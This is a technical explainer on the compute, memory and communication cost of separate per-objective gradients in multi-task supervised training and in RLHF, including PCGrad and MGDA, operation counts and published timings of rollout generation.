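# The cost of a separate backward pass for each objective in RLHF and in supervised multi-task training

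## What are per-objective backward passes, and why would anyone want them?

A backward pass is the step in neural-network training that computes how a small change to each parameter would change one chosen number, such as an error to reduce or a reward to raise. An ordinary training step needs one backward pass. When a model is trained on several objectives at once, such as making a chatbot both helpful and harmless, some methods run a separate pass for each objective and compare the results before changing the model. The extra passes take time, which is a standing objection to these methods.

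How much the objection matters depends on what else happens in a training step. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with the right answers, while in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns from scores on responses it has just generated.

### Supervised training with several objectives

A neural network turns an input into an output using its parameters, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in a large language model. In the forward pass, the input goes through the network layer by layer to produce a prediction. A loss function then scores the prediction with a single number, which is larger the worse the prediction is. The backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one, to compute the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. These rates,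 one per parameter, make up the gradient. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the optimiser moves the parameters a small step the other way.

A backward pass computes the gradient of a single number. If that number is the sum of forty losses, the pass produces the gradient of the sum and never computes the forty separate gradients.

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) gives a typical example of supervised training with several objectives. Its network takes a photograph of a street, labels each pixel by the kind of thing it shows, separates individual objects, and estimates depth. The three tasks share most of the layers, and each task has a smaller set of its own at the end. Each photograph therefore yields three losses. K denotes the number of objectives, so K = 3 here.

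The simplest way to train such a network is scalarisation, which means adding the losses with weights and treating the total as the only loss. One backward pass is then enough, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla(w_1L_1 + \dots + w_KL_K) = w_1\nabla L_1 + \dots + w_K\nabla L_K$$

The right-hand side contains K gradients, but the program never has to compute them one by one because it differentiates the left-hand side directly. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) describes this as a main advantage of simply summing the losses, because each iteration needs one backward pass instead of one per task and doesn't need to keep a separate gradient for each task in memory.

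### One step of RLHF

A language model trained to be helpful has no single right answer to copy, so RLHF uses a reward model to score its responses, as Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one score. People compare pairs of responses, and training adjusts the scores to predict which response they prefer. The predicted probability that people prefer response i to response j is $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores and σ is the logistic function. If one response scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73 per cent. For several objectives, developers can train several reward models, one on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harmlessness, or add simple rules, such as a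 penalty for length.

With the reward models in place, the RLHF loop begins. Each step has four parts.

*Generating rollouts.* The program draws a batch of prompts, and the language model being trained (the policy) generates one or more responses, called rollouts, to each prompt. The policy writes each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones.

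*Scoring.* A forward pass of each reward model over each finished response gives its score. With K objectives, each rollout gets K scores.

*Log-probabilities and advantages.* The program records the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave each token. It usually does the same with a frozen reference copy of the model, because a penalty for diverging from the reference helps keep the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. It then turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better a response, or a token within it, turned out than some baseline expectation. Training aims to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

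*Updating the policy.* Only now does the model change. The program runs a forward pass over the rollouts, computes a loss from the advantages, runs a backward pass and takes an optimiser step. In its basic form the gradient is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position t, $s_t$ is the text before it, π is the policy and $A_t$ is the advantage. Each token pushes the parameters towards making it more probable, with a strength and sign that its advantage sets. Lambert gives one to four such gradient steps per batch of rollouts as common practice, after which the updated policy generates the next batch.

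Much of this work uses one of two algorithms. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues proposed the first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO follows the gradient above but stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has moved a set proportion, say 20 per cent, in the desired direction from its value at generation time. For language models, PPO usually relies on a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward at each token. This prediction is the baseline for the advantage.

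*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic and instead compares several responses to the same prompt (64 per question in the original experiments). A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response receives that same advantage.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *RLHFSpec* that generation and scoring use only forward passes, while the update also needs a backward pass. The amount of work in the update depends on how the program handles the objectives. Under scalarisation, it takes a weighted sum of each rollout's K scores, computes one set of advantages and runs one backward pass. (In GRPO, adding the scores before dividing by the standard deviation gives different advantages from adding them after, but both orders need only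 one backward pass.) To get each objective's gradient separately, the program must keep K sets of advantages and run K backward passes. GRPO can compute the extra advantages with a little more arithmetic, while PPO's critic has to predict each objective's reward separately.

A standard backward pass can't produce the K gradients separately, even though they share the same tokens and the same terms $\nabla\log\pi$ and differ only in the advantages that multiply them. The pass sums over tokens as it goes, so it never holds the gradient of a single token. Storing a gradient for every token would take as many numbers per token as the model has parameters.

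### Lengths, angles and conflicts

The case for separate gradients is easiest to see with a model that has two parameters and two objectives, both of which should rise, so that a step goes along the gradient instead of against it. Let the gradients be

$$g_1 = (1, 0), \qquad g_2 = (-0.5, 1).$$

Raising the first parameter helps the first objective and harms the second. The inner product is $g_1 \cdot g_2 = 1 \times (-0.5) + 0 \times 1 = -0.5$. A negative inner product means the angle between the gradients is wider than 90 degrees (here about 117), so a small step along either gradient makes the other objective worse. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls such gradients conflicting.

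Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), cuts out of each gradient the part that works against the other. It leaves gradients alone if they do not conflict. In the example,

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2 = (1,0) + 0.4\,(-0.5,1) = (0.8,\,0.4)$$

$$g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1 = (-0.5,1) + 0.5\,(1,0) = (0,\,1)$$

Each altered gradient is perpendicular to the other objective's original gradient, and the update is the sum of the two altered gradients, (0.8, 1.4). With more than two objectives, PCGrad compares each gradient with the others in random order.

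The other standard method is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun applied to deep networks. MGDA finds the non-negative weights, summing to one, that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible, and uses that sum as the update. If the sum is not zero, a small enough update improves every objective. If it is zero, the model is at a Pareto stationary point, where no direction improves all the objectives at once.

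Plain addition gives (0.5, 1) in the example, and a small step in that direction also improves both objectives. So conflict alone does no harm, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They worry about conflict when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, so that a step improves the dominant objective less, and harms the other more, than the gradients predict. Making the second gradient ten times longer, (−5, 10), shows the effect of length alone. The table gives each method's update and, in the "gains" columns, its inner products with $g_1$ and $g_2$, which are the rates at which the two objectives improve. Because the updates differ in length, the signs and proportions of the gains matter more than their sizes.

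| Method | Update, g2 = (−0.5, 1) | Gains | Update, g2 = (−5, 10) | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 and 0.75 | (−4, 10) | −4 and 120 |
| PCGrad | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.8 and 1.0 | (0.8, 10.4) | 0.8 and 100 |
| MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | 0.31 and 0.31 | (0.74, 0.44) | 0.74 and 0.74 |

When the second objective has the longer gradient, following the plain sum of the gradients improves that objective but worsens the first. PCGrad and MGDA don't worsen the first objective, though they divide the gains between the two very differently.

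PCGrad and MGDA need the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them, which can't be recovered from the sum alone. The sum (0.5, 1) would be the same if both objectives had the gradient (0.25, 0.5) and agreed completely. Both methods still produce a weighted sum of the gradients: PCGrad's update in the first case is $1.5\,g_1 + 1.4\,g_2$, and MGDA's is $\tfrac{7}{13}g_1 + \tfrac{6}{13}g_2$. Someone who knew those weights beforehand could have scalarised the objectives with them and run one backward pass. The methods run separate passes to find the weights, which they must recompute at every step.

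### Is it worth having?

Objectives do conflict in RLHF. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from a version of the language model Mistral-7B that scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness on one dataset. Training it with PPO for helpfulness alone changed the scores to 9.52 and −11.77, and training it for harmlessness alone changed them to −7.21 and 13.05. MGDA reached a much better balance, with 7.34 and 5.94. Li and colleagues criticize MGDA because the shortest gradient has the most influence on its update, and a short gradient may belong to an objective that has little left to gain. In the table's second case, MGDA gives the long gradient a weight of only about 4 per cent. Their own variant, which rescales the gradients first, reached 7.48 and 7.92.

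That result is weaker evidence for full per-objective backward passes than it looks, because Li and colleagues used the gradients of the model's last layer instead of the full gradients. Storing a full gradient for each objective would have taken too much memory.

There is also a serious argument that separate gradients aren't worth computing, however little compute they take. Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several related methods with a plain sum of the losses. When they trained the plain sum with the usual stabilising techniques from single-task learning, no method consistently beat it. They suspect that the multi-gradient methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which regularisers that need less compute can do as well. They tested supervised and reinforcement learning benchmarks but not RLHF, so the question remains open for language models, and such an uncertain benefit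 is much easier to justify when the extra compute is small.

### Relative and absolute cost

A supervised training step consists almost entirely of forward and backward passes, so extra backward passes lengthen it considerably. An RLHF step also includes generating rollouts and scoring them. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements in which generation alone took 64 to 82 per cent of the time. The program generates the rollouts once, however many gradients it computes from them, and it needs all K scores even under scalarisation. Do the extra backward passes therefore matter less in RLHF than in supervised training?

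The overhead of an extra gradient can be measured as added time or as relative overhead, which is the added time divided by the time of the same step with scalarised objectives. Suppose an extra gradient takes ten seconds. If a supervised step takes 15 seconds, the relative overhead is 67 per cent. If an RLHF step has the same 15 seconds of training work plus 60 seconds of generating and scoring, the relative overhead is only 13 per cent. The added time is the same in both cases, and over a thousand steps it comes to 2.8 hours.

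## What do separate gradients cost in supervised multi-task training?

An extra gradient adds about two thirds to the time of a supervised training step, because the backward pass accounts for roughly two thirds of the arithmetic in ordinary training. This estimate is based on counting multiplications and additions, and it applies only when all objectives use the same examples. Real runs have been both faster and slower than this estimate.

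### Counting operations

Almost all of a language model's parameters are entries in weight matrices. For each token, a layer multiplies a vector of input activations x by a matrix W to produce the output y = Wx. Each entry of W is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations per token in the forward pass.

In the backward pass, each layer starts from δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and computes two products:

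$$\nabla_W L = \delta x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x L = W^\top \delta$$

For each weight matrix W, the backward pass computes $\delta x^\top$, which the optimiser uses to change the weights, and $W^\top\delta$, which the layer below uses as its own δ. Each product again takes about two operations per entry of W, so the backward pass takes about 4P operations per token, and the forward and backward passes together take about 6P.

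For a model with 7 billion parameters, that makes 42 billion operations per token. Eight accelerators that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second would need about 6.6 seconds to process a batch of 500,000 tokens, including 4.4 seconds for the backward pass.

The count leaves out the attention mechanism's comparisons between tokens, which grow with the length of the text. These also take about twice as much computation in the backward pass as in the forward pass, so including them would leave the proportions roughly the same. The optimiser step takes a few operations per parameter and happens once per batch, however many objectives there are.

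When K objectives use the same data, they share the activations x and the weights W, and only δ differs. The program can therefore run one forward pass, keep the activations and run K backward passes from them, which takes 2P + 4PK operations per token. PyTorch discards activations during the backward pass unless the programmer asks it to keep them. If the program doesn't keep them, it has to repeat the forward pass for each objective, which brings the total to 6PK operations per token.

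Training programs for large models often save memory with activation recomputation (also called gradient checkpointing). They keep only some of the activations and recompute the rest during each backward pass, which adds about 2P operations per pass. One objective then takes 8P operations, and K objectives take 2P + 6PK.

The table gives operations per token, with the multiple of the one-objective cost in brackets.

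| K | Shared forward pass (2P + 4PK) | Repeated forward pass (6PK) | Activation recomputation (2P + 6PK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6P | 6P | 8P |
| 2 | 10P (1.67) | 12P (2) | 14P (1.75) |
| 4 | 18P (3) | 24P (4) | 26P (3.25) |
| 8 | 34P (5.67) | 48P (8) | 50P (6.25) |

The repeated fraction f is the compute for one extra gradient divided by the compute for a one-objective update. It is 4P/6P = 2/3 with a shared forward pass, 1 with a repeated one, and 6P/8P = 3/4 with recomputation. Since the update takes nearly all the compute in a supervised step, the relative overhead for K objectives is (K − 1)f. With a shared forward pass, eight objectives add 7 × 2/3, or 467 per cent.

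The value for recomputation assumes that the backward passes run one after another. If all K passes went through each layer together, they could share one recomputation. The total would then be 4P + 4PK, and f would fall to 1/2.

### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune large models with low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze each weight matrix, add to it the product of two much thinner matrices, and train only the thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank-16 adapters, they train 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million, less than 1 per cent as many.

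The reduction in arithmetic is smaller. The forward pass still multiplies by W, which takes 2P operations per token. The backward pass still computes $W^\top\delta$ at every layer to carry the gradient to the adapters in earlier layers, but it can skip $\delta x^\top$ for the frozen matrices, so it takes about 2P operations per token instead of 4P.

| | Full training: cost of an extra gradient | f | LoRA: cost of an extra gradient | f |
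|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared forward pass | 4P | 2/3 | 2P | 1/2 |
| Repeated forward pass | 6P | 1 | 4P | 1 |
| Activation recomputation | 6P | 3/4 | 4P | 2/3 |

When objectives share a forward pass, LoRA halves the time that each extra gradient adds. The relative overhead per extra objective falls only from 67 to 50 per cent, because LoRA also shortens the ordinary training step.

### Do the objectives share their data?

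All these figures assume that every example contributes to all K losses. *FAMO* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) states that separate gradients take time proportional to K, and gives the same condition in a footnote. Sener and Koltun's street photographs meet this condition, so each objective's backward pass has to go through every photograph.

The cost is quite different when each task has its own examples. A translation model that learns from twenty languages may have twenty objectives, but each sentence belongs to only one of them. A batch of N tokens splits into parts with $n_1, \dots, n_K$ tokens, and the program runs a forward and a backward pass over each part:

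$$6P n_1 + 6P n_2 + \dots + 6P n_K = 6PN$$

Computing a separate gradient for each task takes the same total computation as a single pass over the mixed batch, however many tasks there are. Most programs already divide a batch into micro-batches that fit in memory, process them in turn and add up the gradients. If each micro-batch contains examples from only one task, the program can run the same number of passes as before and only has to sum each task's gradients in its own buffer.

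A program loses this saving if it runs one forward pass over a mixed batch and then K backward passes from it, because each backward pass goes through every example, including those that contribute nothing to that pass's objective. The program then does as much arithmetic as it would with shared data.

When RLHF gives each response several rewards, the objectives share data, because every response contributes to every objective's gradient. Reinforcement learning over several domains usually has separate data for each domain. For example, a batch might mix math problems, where a program checks responses against known answers, with chat prompts, where a reward model scores them. Each response then belongs to one domain and has one reward.

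In some training, certain objectives apply to every response and others to only some. Suppose that helpfulness and brevity apply to every response and a safety score applies to a fifth of them. The average token then has 2.2 objectives, and a program that skips the irrelevant responses runs the equivalent of 2.2 full backward passes instead of 3. With a shared forward pass, its relative overhead is 1.2 × 2/3, or 80 per cent, compared with 133 per cent if all three objectives applied to every response.

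GRPO can create such gaps by itself. When all the responses to a prompt get the same score on one objective, as they might on a simple safety check, their advantages on that objective are zero. The program can then leave those responses out of that objective's backward pass without changing the gradient.

### Memory and communication

The gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model occupies 14 GB in bfloat16, which uses two bytes per number. Scalarised training stores only one gradient. A method that measures the angles between the objectives' gradients usually keeps them all until the last one is complete, which takes 56 GB for four objectives and 112 GB for eight. Programs that add up gradients in 32-bit precision need twice as much memory.

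Micro-batches don't reduce this. The method compares whole-batch gradients, so the program has to accumulate all K of them in parallel as it works through the micro-batches.

Sharding makes the buffers more manageable because each device holds only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimiser data. A 14 GB gradient split over eight devices takes 1.75 GB on each. A common set-up with the Adam optimiser uses about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, one gradient, a high-precision copy of the weights and Adam's running averages. That comes to 14 GB per device for the same model, so each further gradient adds an eighth to that total.

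PCGrad can need more than K buffers because it projects each gradient against the original versions of the others, so it may keep both the originals and the projected copies. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) estimate peak memory per device by counting the stored and projected gradients together, multiplying by the size of a gradient, and dividing by the number of devices. Two objectives then need four buffers, or 7 GB per device in the example. With LoRA at rank 16, a gradient is about a tenth of a gigabyte, so the buffers take up little memory.

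A shared forward pass also has to keep its activations in memory until the last backward pass has used them, whereas ordinary training frees them as the backward pass proceeds. With long responses, activation memory can become the tighter limit.

Separate gradients increase the traffic between devices too. Each device processes part of the batch, and the devices then add up their results. Under scalarisation they add up one gradient. A multi-gradient method needs the full sum for each objective before it can compare them. With two devices that have computed gradients $a_1, a_2$ and $b_1, b_2$ for two objectives, the inner product that matters is

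$$(a_1 + b_1)\cdot(a_2 + b_2) = a_1\cdot a_2 + b_1\cdot b_2 + a_1\cdot b_2 + b_1\cdot a_2$$

and neither device can compute the last two terms alone.

In a typical form of sharded training, each device receives the missing slices of the weights before the forward pass and again before the backward pass, then exchanges gradients. For the 7-billion-parameter model on eight devices, each of these three transfers moves 7/8 of 14 GB, or 12.25 GB, per device, so one objective takes 36.75 GB. If the forward pass is shared, each further objective repeats only the second weight transfer and the gradient exchange. This adds 24.5 GB, or two thirds of the traffic for one objective, and the arithmetic grows by the same proportion. A program that normally overlaps its communication with computation should therefore still be able to do so.

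When each task has its own data, the main remaining overhead may be exchanging gradients. A program that exchanges gradients once per batch must now do so K times, though the amount of arithmetic stays the same. If it already exchanges them after every micro-batch, separate gradients add no exchanges.

Comparing the gradients afterwards requires very little communication between devices. Each device computes the inner products of its own slices of the gradients, and the devices then add up a few numbers for each pair of objectives.

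### Measured run times

Researchers have timed multi-gradient methods mostly on small image networks. The table compares some of their measurements with the count for a shared forward pass, 1 + (K − 1) × 2/3. Both columns give time as a multiple of the comparison run's time.

| Benchmark and comparison | K | Count | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, PCGrad against plain sum (Kurin and colleagues) | 40 | 27 | about 35 |
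| Cityscapes, PCGrad against plain sum (Kurin and colleagues) | 2 | 1.67 | about 1.3 |
| NYU-v2, MGDA against MARIGOLD (Chen and colleagues) | 3 | 2.33 | 2.47 |
| Cityscapes, MGDA against MARIGOLD (Chen and colleagues) | 2 | 1.67 | 1.63 |

CelebA contains 200,000 face photographs, each labeled for 40 attributes. Kurin and colleagues used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with one linear classifier per attribute, so the objectives shared nearly all the arithmetic. The measured factor of about 35 is between the 27 calculated for a shared forward pass and the 40 calculated for a repeated one. PCGrad also compares each of the 40 gradients with the 39 others, which can require up to 1,560 projections per step. These projections could account for some of the time in a network this small.

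On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with two tasks, PCGrad took only 30 per cent longer than training on the plain sum of the losses. The network had a large separate module for each task. An extra backward pass repeats only the work in the shared layers, because each task's own module needs just one backward pass under either method. If the shared layers did about 45 per cent of the arithmetic, counting operations would also give a 30 per cent increase.

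In the same experiments, MGDA and two similar methods used the gradient at the output of the last shared layer, which normally saves time because the separate passes can stop there. On CelebA they took 1.05 to 2.4 times as long as the plain sum. On Cityscapes they took 1.6 to 2.3 times as long, which was slower than PCGrad, even though PCGrad uses full gradients, because the shared layer's output was large relative to the number of parameters.

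The other two rows of the table come from *Feed m Birds with One Scone* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which reports training times for SegNet, another image network, on a single V100 GPU. With three tasks, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 375 seconds with MGDA and 152 with MARIGOLD, the paper's own method, which adjusts the weights of the objectives without computing a separate gradient for each one. With two tasks, an epoch took 163 seconds with MGDA and 100 with MARIGOLD.

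Chen and colleagues do not report a time for a scalarised run, so the close match with the count is partly luck. MARIGOLD trains the model and also adjusts the weights, which should take at least as long as training with fixed weights. MGDA's overhead compared with scalarisation was therefore probably at least 147 per cent with three tasks and 63 per cent with two.

Some methods also take a long time to choose the update after computing the gradients. Nash-MTL treats the objectives as players in a bargaining game and solves that game at each step. On a toy problem with two losses and two parameters, Liu and colleagues found that Nash-MTL took about 25 times as long as their own method, FAMO, which took about as long as ordinary training. Two backward passes in place of one can't explain a factor of 25, so most of the extra time must have gone to solving the bargaining problem. That problem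 has only one weight per objective, however many parameters the model has, so solving it should take a much smaller share of the training time for a large language model. On their four supervised benchmarks, which had between 2 and 40 tasks, Liu and colleagues report that the methods that need all the gradients take longer as the number of tasks grows.

The number of backward passes predicts training time least accurately on a reinforcement learning benchmark, Meta-World's MT50. In it, a simulated robot arm learns 50 tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button. Kurin and colleagues needed about 15 hours for a run with the plain sum of the losses. Runs with PCGrad, MGDA or GradDrop, which randomly masks conflicting entries of the gradients, took more than a week, at least 11 times as long. Yet each piece of experience belongs to one task, so computing the gradients separately could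 have added almost no arithmetic.

The network, with three layers of 400 units, may have been too small for the amount of arithmetic to determine the running time. On a network of that size, a graphics card spends much of its time starting operations instead of carrying them out, so fifty small backward passes can take far longer than one large one. The separate passes would also have been slow if each one covered the whole mixed batch. A large language model keeps an accelerator busy even on a small micro-batch, so startup time is much less likely to be a problem there. The result does show that separate gradients can add substantial time even in reinforcement learning. They add relatively little only when the rest of the training step takes much longer than they do, which evidently wasn't the case here.

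### Gradient surgery on a language model

Cai and colleagues report a timing for reinforcement learning on language models of realistic size. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with a variant of GRPO on a mixture of mathematics and chat, and in some runs also on instruction following. Their method, Modular Gradient Surgery, applies PCGrad separately within each module of the network, such as the attention block of one layer. If two domains conflict in only some modules, the method changes only the gradients in those modules.

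With two domains, applying gradient surgery module by module raised the average score over all benchmarks from 25.9 to 30.2 for Llama and from 40.4 to 44.9 for Qwen, compared with simply mixing the data. Most of this gain came from the surgery itself, since PCGrad on the whole gradient reached 30.1 and 44.2. With three domains, module-by-module surgery beat simple mixing by 5.3 points for Llama but only 0.4 for Qwen.

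The surgery took about 163 seconds of a training run of about 30 hours, or 0.15 per cent of the time, which Cai and colleagues call negligible. If the run had about 480 steps, as was usual in their experiments, the surgery took about a third of a second in each step of nearly four minutes.

The 163 seconds cover the projections but not the backward passes that produce the gradients. Projecting one gradient against another takes an inner product, a squared length and a subtraction, at about 2P operations each. The total is about 6P, the same as training on a single token. Two objectives need at most two projections per step, regardless of the number of tokens in the batch.

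The separate backward passes probably added little compute too, because each prompt belonged to one domain and had that domain's reward, so the algorithm only had to divide the batch between the domains. This doesn't apply to RLHF with several rewards per response. In each step the model wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts. If those 512 responses averaged 1,000 tokens and each had two rewards, the second gradient would require another backward pass over 512,000 tokens, at 4P operations per token. That pass would take about 170,000 times as much arithmetic as the projections.

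## How much of an RLHF step goes to generating and scoring responses?

In most published timings, generating responses takes longer than any other part of an RLHF step, but its share of the step's time ranges from under 25% to nearly 90%. Scoring usually takes far less. The more time generation and scoring take together, the smaller the relative overhead of an extra backward pass.

Most of the timings come from reinforcement learning on mathematics and other problems whose answers a program can check. Generation and the policy update work the same way as in RLHF with reward models, but responses tend to be longer and scoring takes less work.

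### Published timings

In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on 16 Huawei Ascend 910B accelerators. Their framework, AReaL, can generate new responses while it updates the policy, but they ran it synchronously. Each update waited for the whole batch of responses, so the phase times add up to the step time. Over the first 60 steps, rollouts took 49 per cent of the time on average.

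Gholipour and colleagues used realistic prompt and response lengths, which they matched to a week of recorded traffic from a production service on Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of using a set of maths problems. When they lengthened the responses to imitate long reasoning, rollouts' share of the step rose from 49 to 58 per cent. The rest went to evaluating rewards, updating the policy and sending the new weights to the generation engine, so the update took at most 51 per cent of the step with the recorded lengths and 42 per cent with the longer ones. They tested only one model, on 16 accelerators, and present the result only as an illustration.

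Other papers give higher figures, some of them with a less certain origin:

- Wang and colleagues put generation at more than 68.4 per cent of an RLHF iteration. They credit the number to two earlier papers in one passage and to their own chart in another.
- Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SortedRL*, give up to 70 per cent for responses of up to 16,000 tokens. The chart they use to illustrate the point comes from an 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000.
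- Xi, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-RL*, timed Qwen3-8B-Base on two sets of maths problems and varied the limit from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Above 8,000 tokens, generation took more than 70 per cent of the time.
- Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, give over 90 per cent, which they attribute to the paper on OpenRLHF, another training framework. Gholipour and colleagues then cite *APRIL* as one of two sources for the same figure.

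All four papers propose ways to speed up generation, as do Zhao and colleagues, who measured the 64 to 82 per cent mentioned earlier. Researchers proposing such methods have good reason to test them where generation is slow. Gholipour and colleagues point out that long mathematical reasoning produces very uneven response lengths, the condition under which several of these methods gain most. The timings may therefore be a poor guide to an RLHF run on ordinary chat, even if they are accurate.

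*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives a time breakdown from a team that had no such method to promote. The team trained two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese, using group-relative advantages as in GRPO. They trained all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model and used LoRA to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. Over 150 steps with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the time divided as follows.

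| Phase | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 37% | 23% |
| Policy training | 22% | 41% |
| Log-probabilities | 16% | 28% |
| Preparing the generation engine | 15% | 5% |
| Remainder | 10% | 3% |

Generation was the longest phase for the smaller model, but it took a much smaller share of the step than in the papers on faster generation. For the larger model, policy training took nearly twice as long as generation.

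In a second stage, the same team raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, and generation then took 81 per cent of a typical step for the 8B model and 87 per cent for the 30B model. They also changed several other settings, so longer responses may not account for the whole increase. Still, high shares clearly also appear in papers that aren't proposing a speed-up.

The next table sets these runs beside the survey's.

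| Source | Model | Hardware and framework | Response length | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 16 Ascend 910B, AReaL | As in production traffic | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 16 Ascend 910B, AReaL | Lengthened | 58% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Qwen3-8B | 4 GPUs, NeMo-RL | Limit of 4,096 | 37% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 GPUs, NeMo-RL | Limit of 4,096 | 23% |
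| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Qwen3-8B | 8 GPUs, NeMo-RL | Limit of 16,384 | 81% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 GPUs, NeMo-RL | Limit of 16,384 | 87% |

Papers also divide the step into phases differently. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains a reward model that writes critiques, counts calculating old log-probabilities as part of the update. The Cantonese team lists log-probabilities separately. Adding them to policy training would raise the 8B model's update share from 22 to 38 per cent. The higher figure would exaggerate the cost of separate gradients, because a program computes the log-probabilities once however many gradients it needs.

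### The same step in arithmetic

Counting operations gives a very different picture. Take a policy with P parameters, two reward models of the same size and no critic. For each token of a response, the step needs

- 2P operations to generate the token;
- 4P for its log-probabilities, with one forward pass through the policy and one through the reference model;
- 4P for scoring, with one forward pass through each reward model;
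- 6P for the policy update.

The total is 16P, of which generation accounts for 2P (12.5 per cent) and the update for 6P (37.5 per cent). One more backward pass adds 4P, an increase of 25 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in supervised training. The relative increase would therefore be much smaller in RLHF even if every operation took equally long.

Some programs need fewer forward passes because they record the old probabilities as the policy generates, as in the loop that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes. This would reduce the total to 14P, and an extra backward pass would then add 29 per cent to it. Other programs recompute the old probabilities because the generation and training engines can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights.

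In the Cantonese runs, time was far from proportional to arithmetic. The team used activation recomputation, so an update took about 8P operations per token for the 8B model and 6P for the 30B model with LoRA, where P is the number of parameters in use. Generation took 2P for both. For the 8B model, generation therefore needed a quarter of the arithmetic of training, yet it took 0.99 hours while training took 0.60. Each operation took about 6.6 times as long in generation as in training.

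For the 30B model, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.7, and slow training seems the most likely reason. Generation took about as long as for the 8B model, but training took almost three times as long on twice as many GPUs, even though the two runs processed similar numbers of tokens and the 30B model used fewer than half as many parameters per token. The 30B model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. This can leave each sub-network with too little work to keep a GPU busy, but the team doesn't say whether that was the cause.

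### Why generation takes so long

The policy generates a response one token at a time, whereas an update can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. This matters because an accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory before multiplying by them. Each read of a weight matrix is used for thousands of tokens during an update, but for only one token from each response in progress during generation.

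Suppose an Nvidia H100 generates text with an 8-billion-parameter model, whose weights occupy 16 GB. The H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is 16 billion operations, which take 0.04 milliseconds at the 400 trillion operations per second assumed earlier. When the H100 generates a single response, it therefore spends less than 1 per cent of its time calculating. It has to generate about 120 responses at once before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights.

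Larger batches help less when the responses are long. The program stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text. It must read each response's cache for every new token, and responses with different text can't share those reads. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token. With 100 responses of 4,000 tokens each, the cache is 52 GB, more than three times the size of the weights. Reading the cache and the weights takes about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 4.

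The batch also shrinks as responses finish. Wang and colleagues recorded two copies of a model generating at the same time. One still had 24 responses in progress and produced 1,453 tokens per second, while the other had one response left and produced 103. That last response grew only 1.7 times as fast as each of the 24, so most of the second copy's capacity was unused. Moving five responses to it from the busier copy raised the combined speed by 40 per cent.

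These last long responses, known as stragglers, delay the whole step when the update has to wait for them. They occur in ordinary conversation as well as in mathematics. In a collection of a million chats with language models, Wang and colleagues found a median response of 378 tokens, and one response in twenty had at least 1,373. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *BatchGen*, report a more extreme spread for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In a production trace, the longest response was 9.2 times as long as the 95th percentile. They estimate that existing generation engines lose between 10 and 70 per cent of the performance their GPUs could achieve because of such imbalances. *History Rhymes* (2025) also describes uneven rollouts as a persistent bottleneck.

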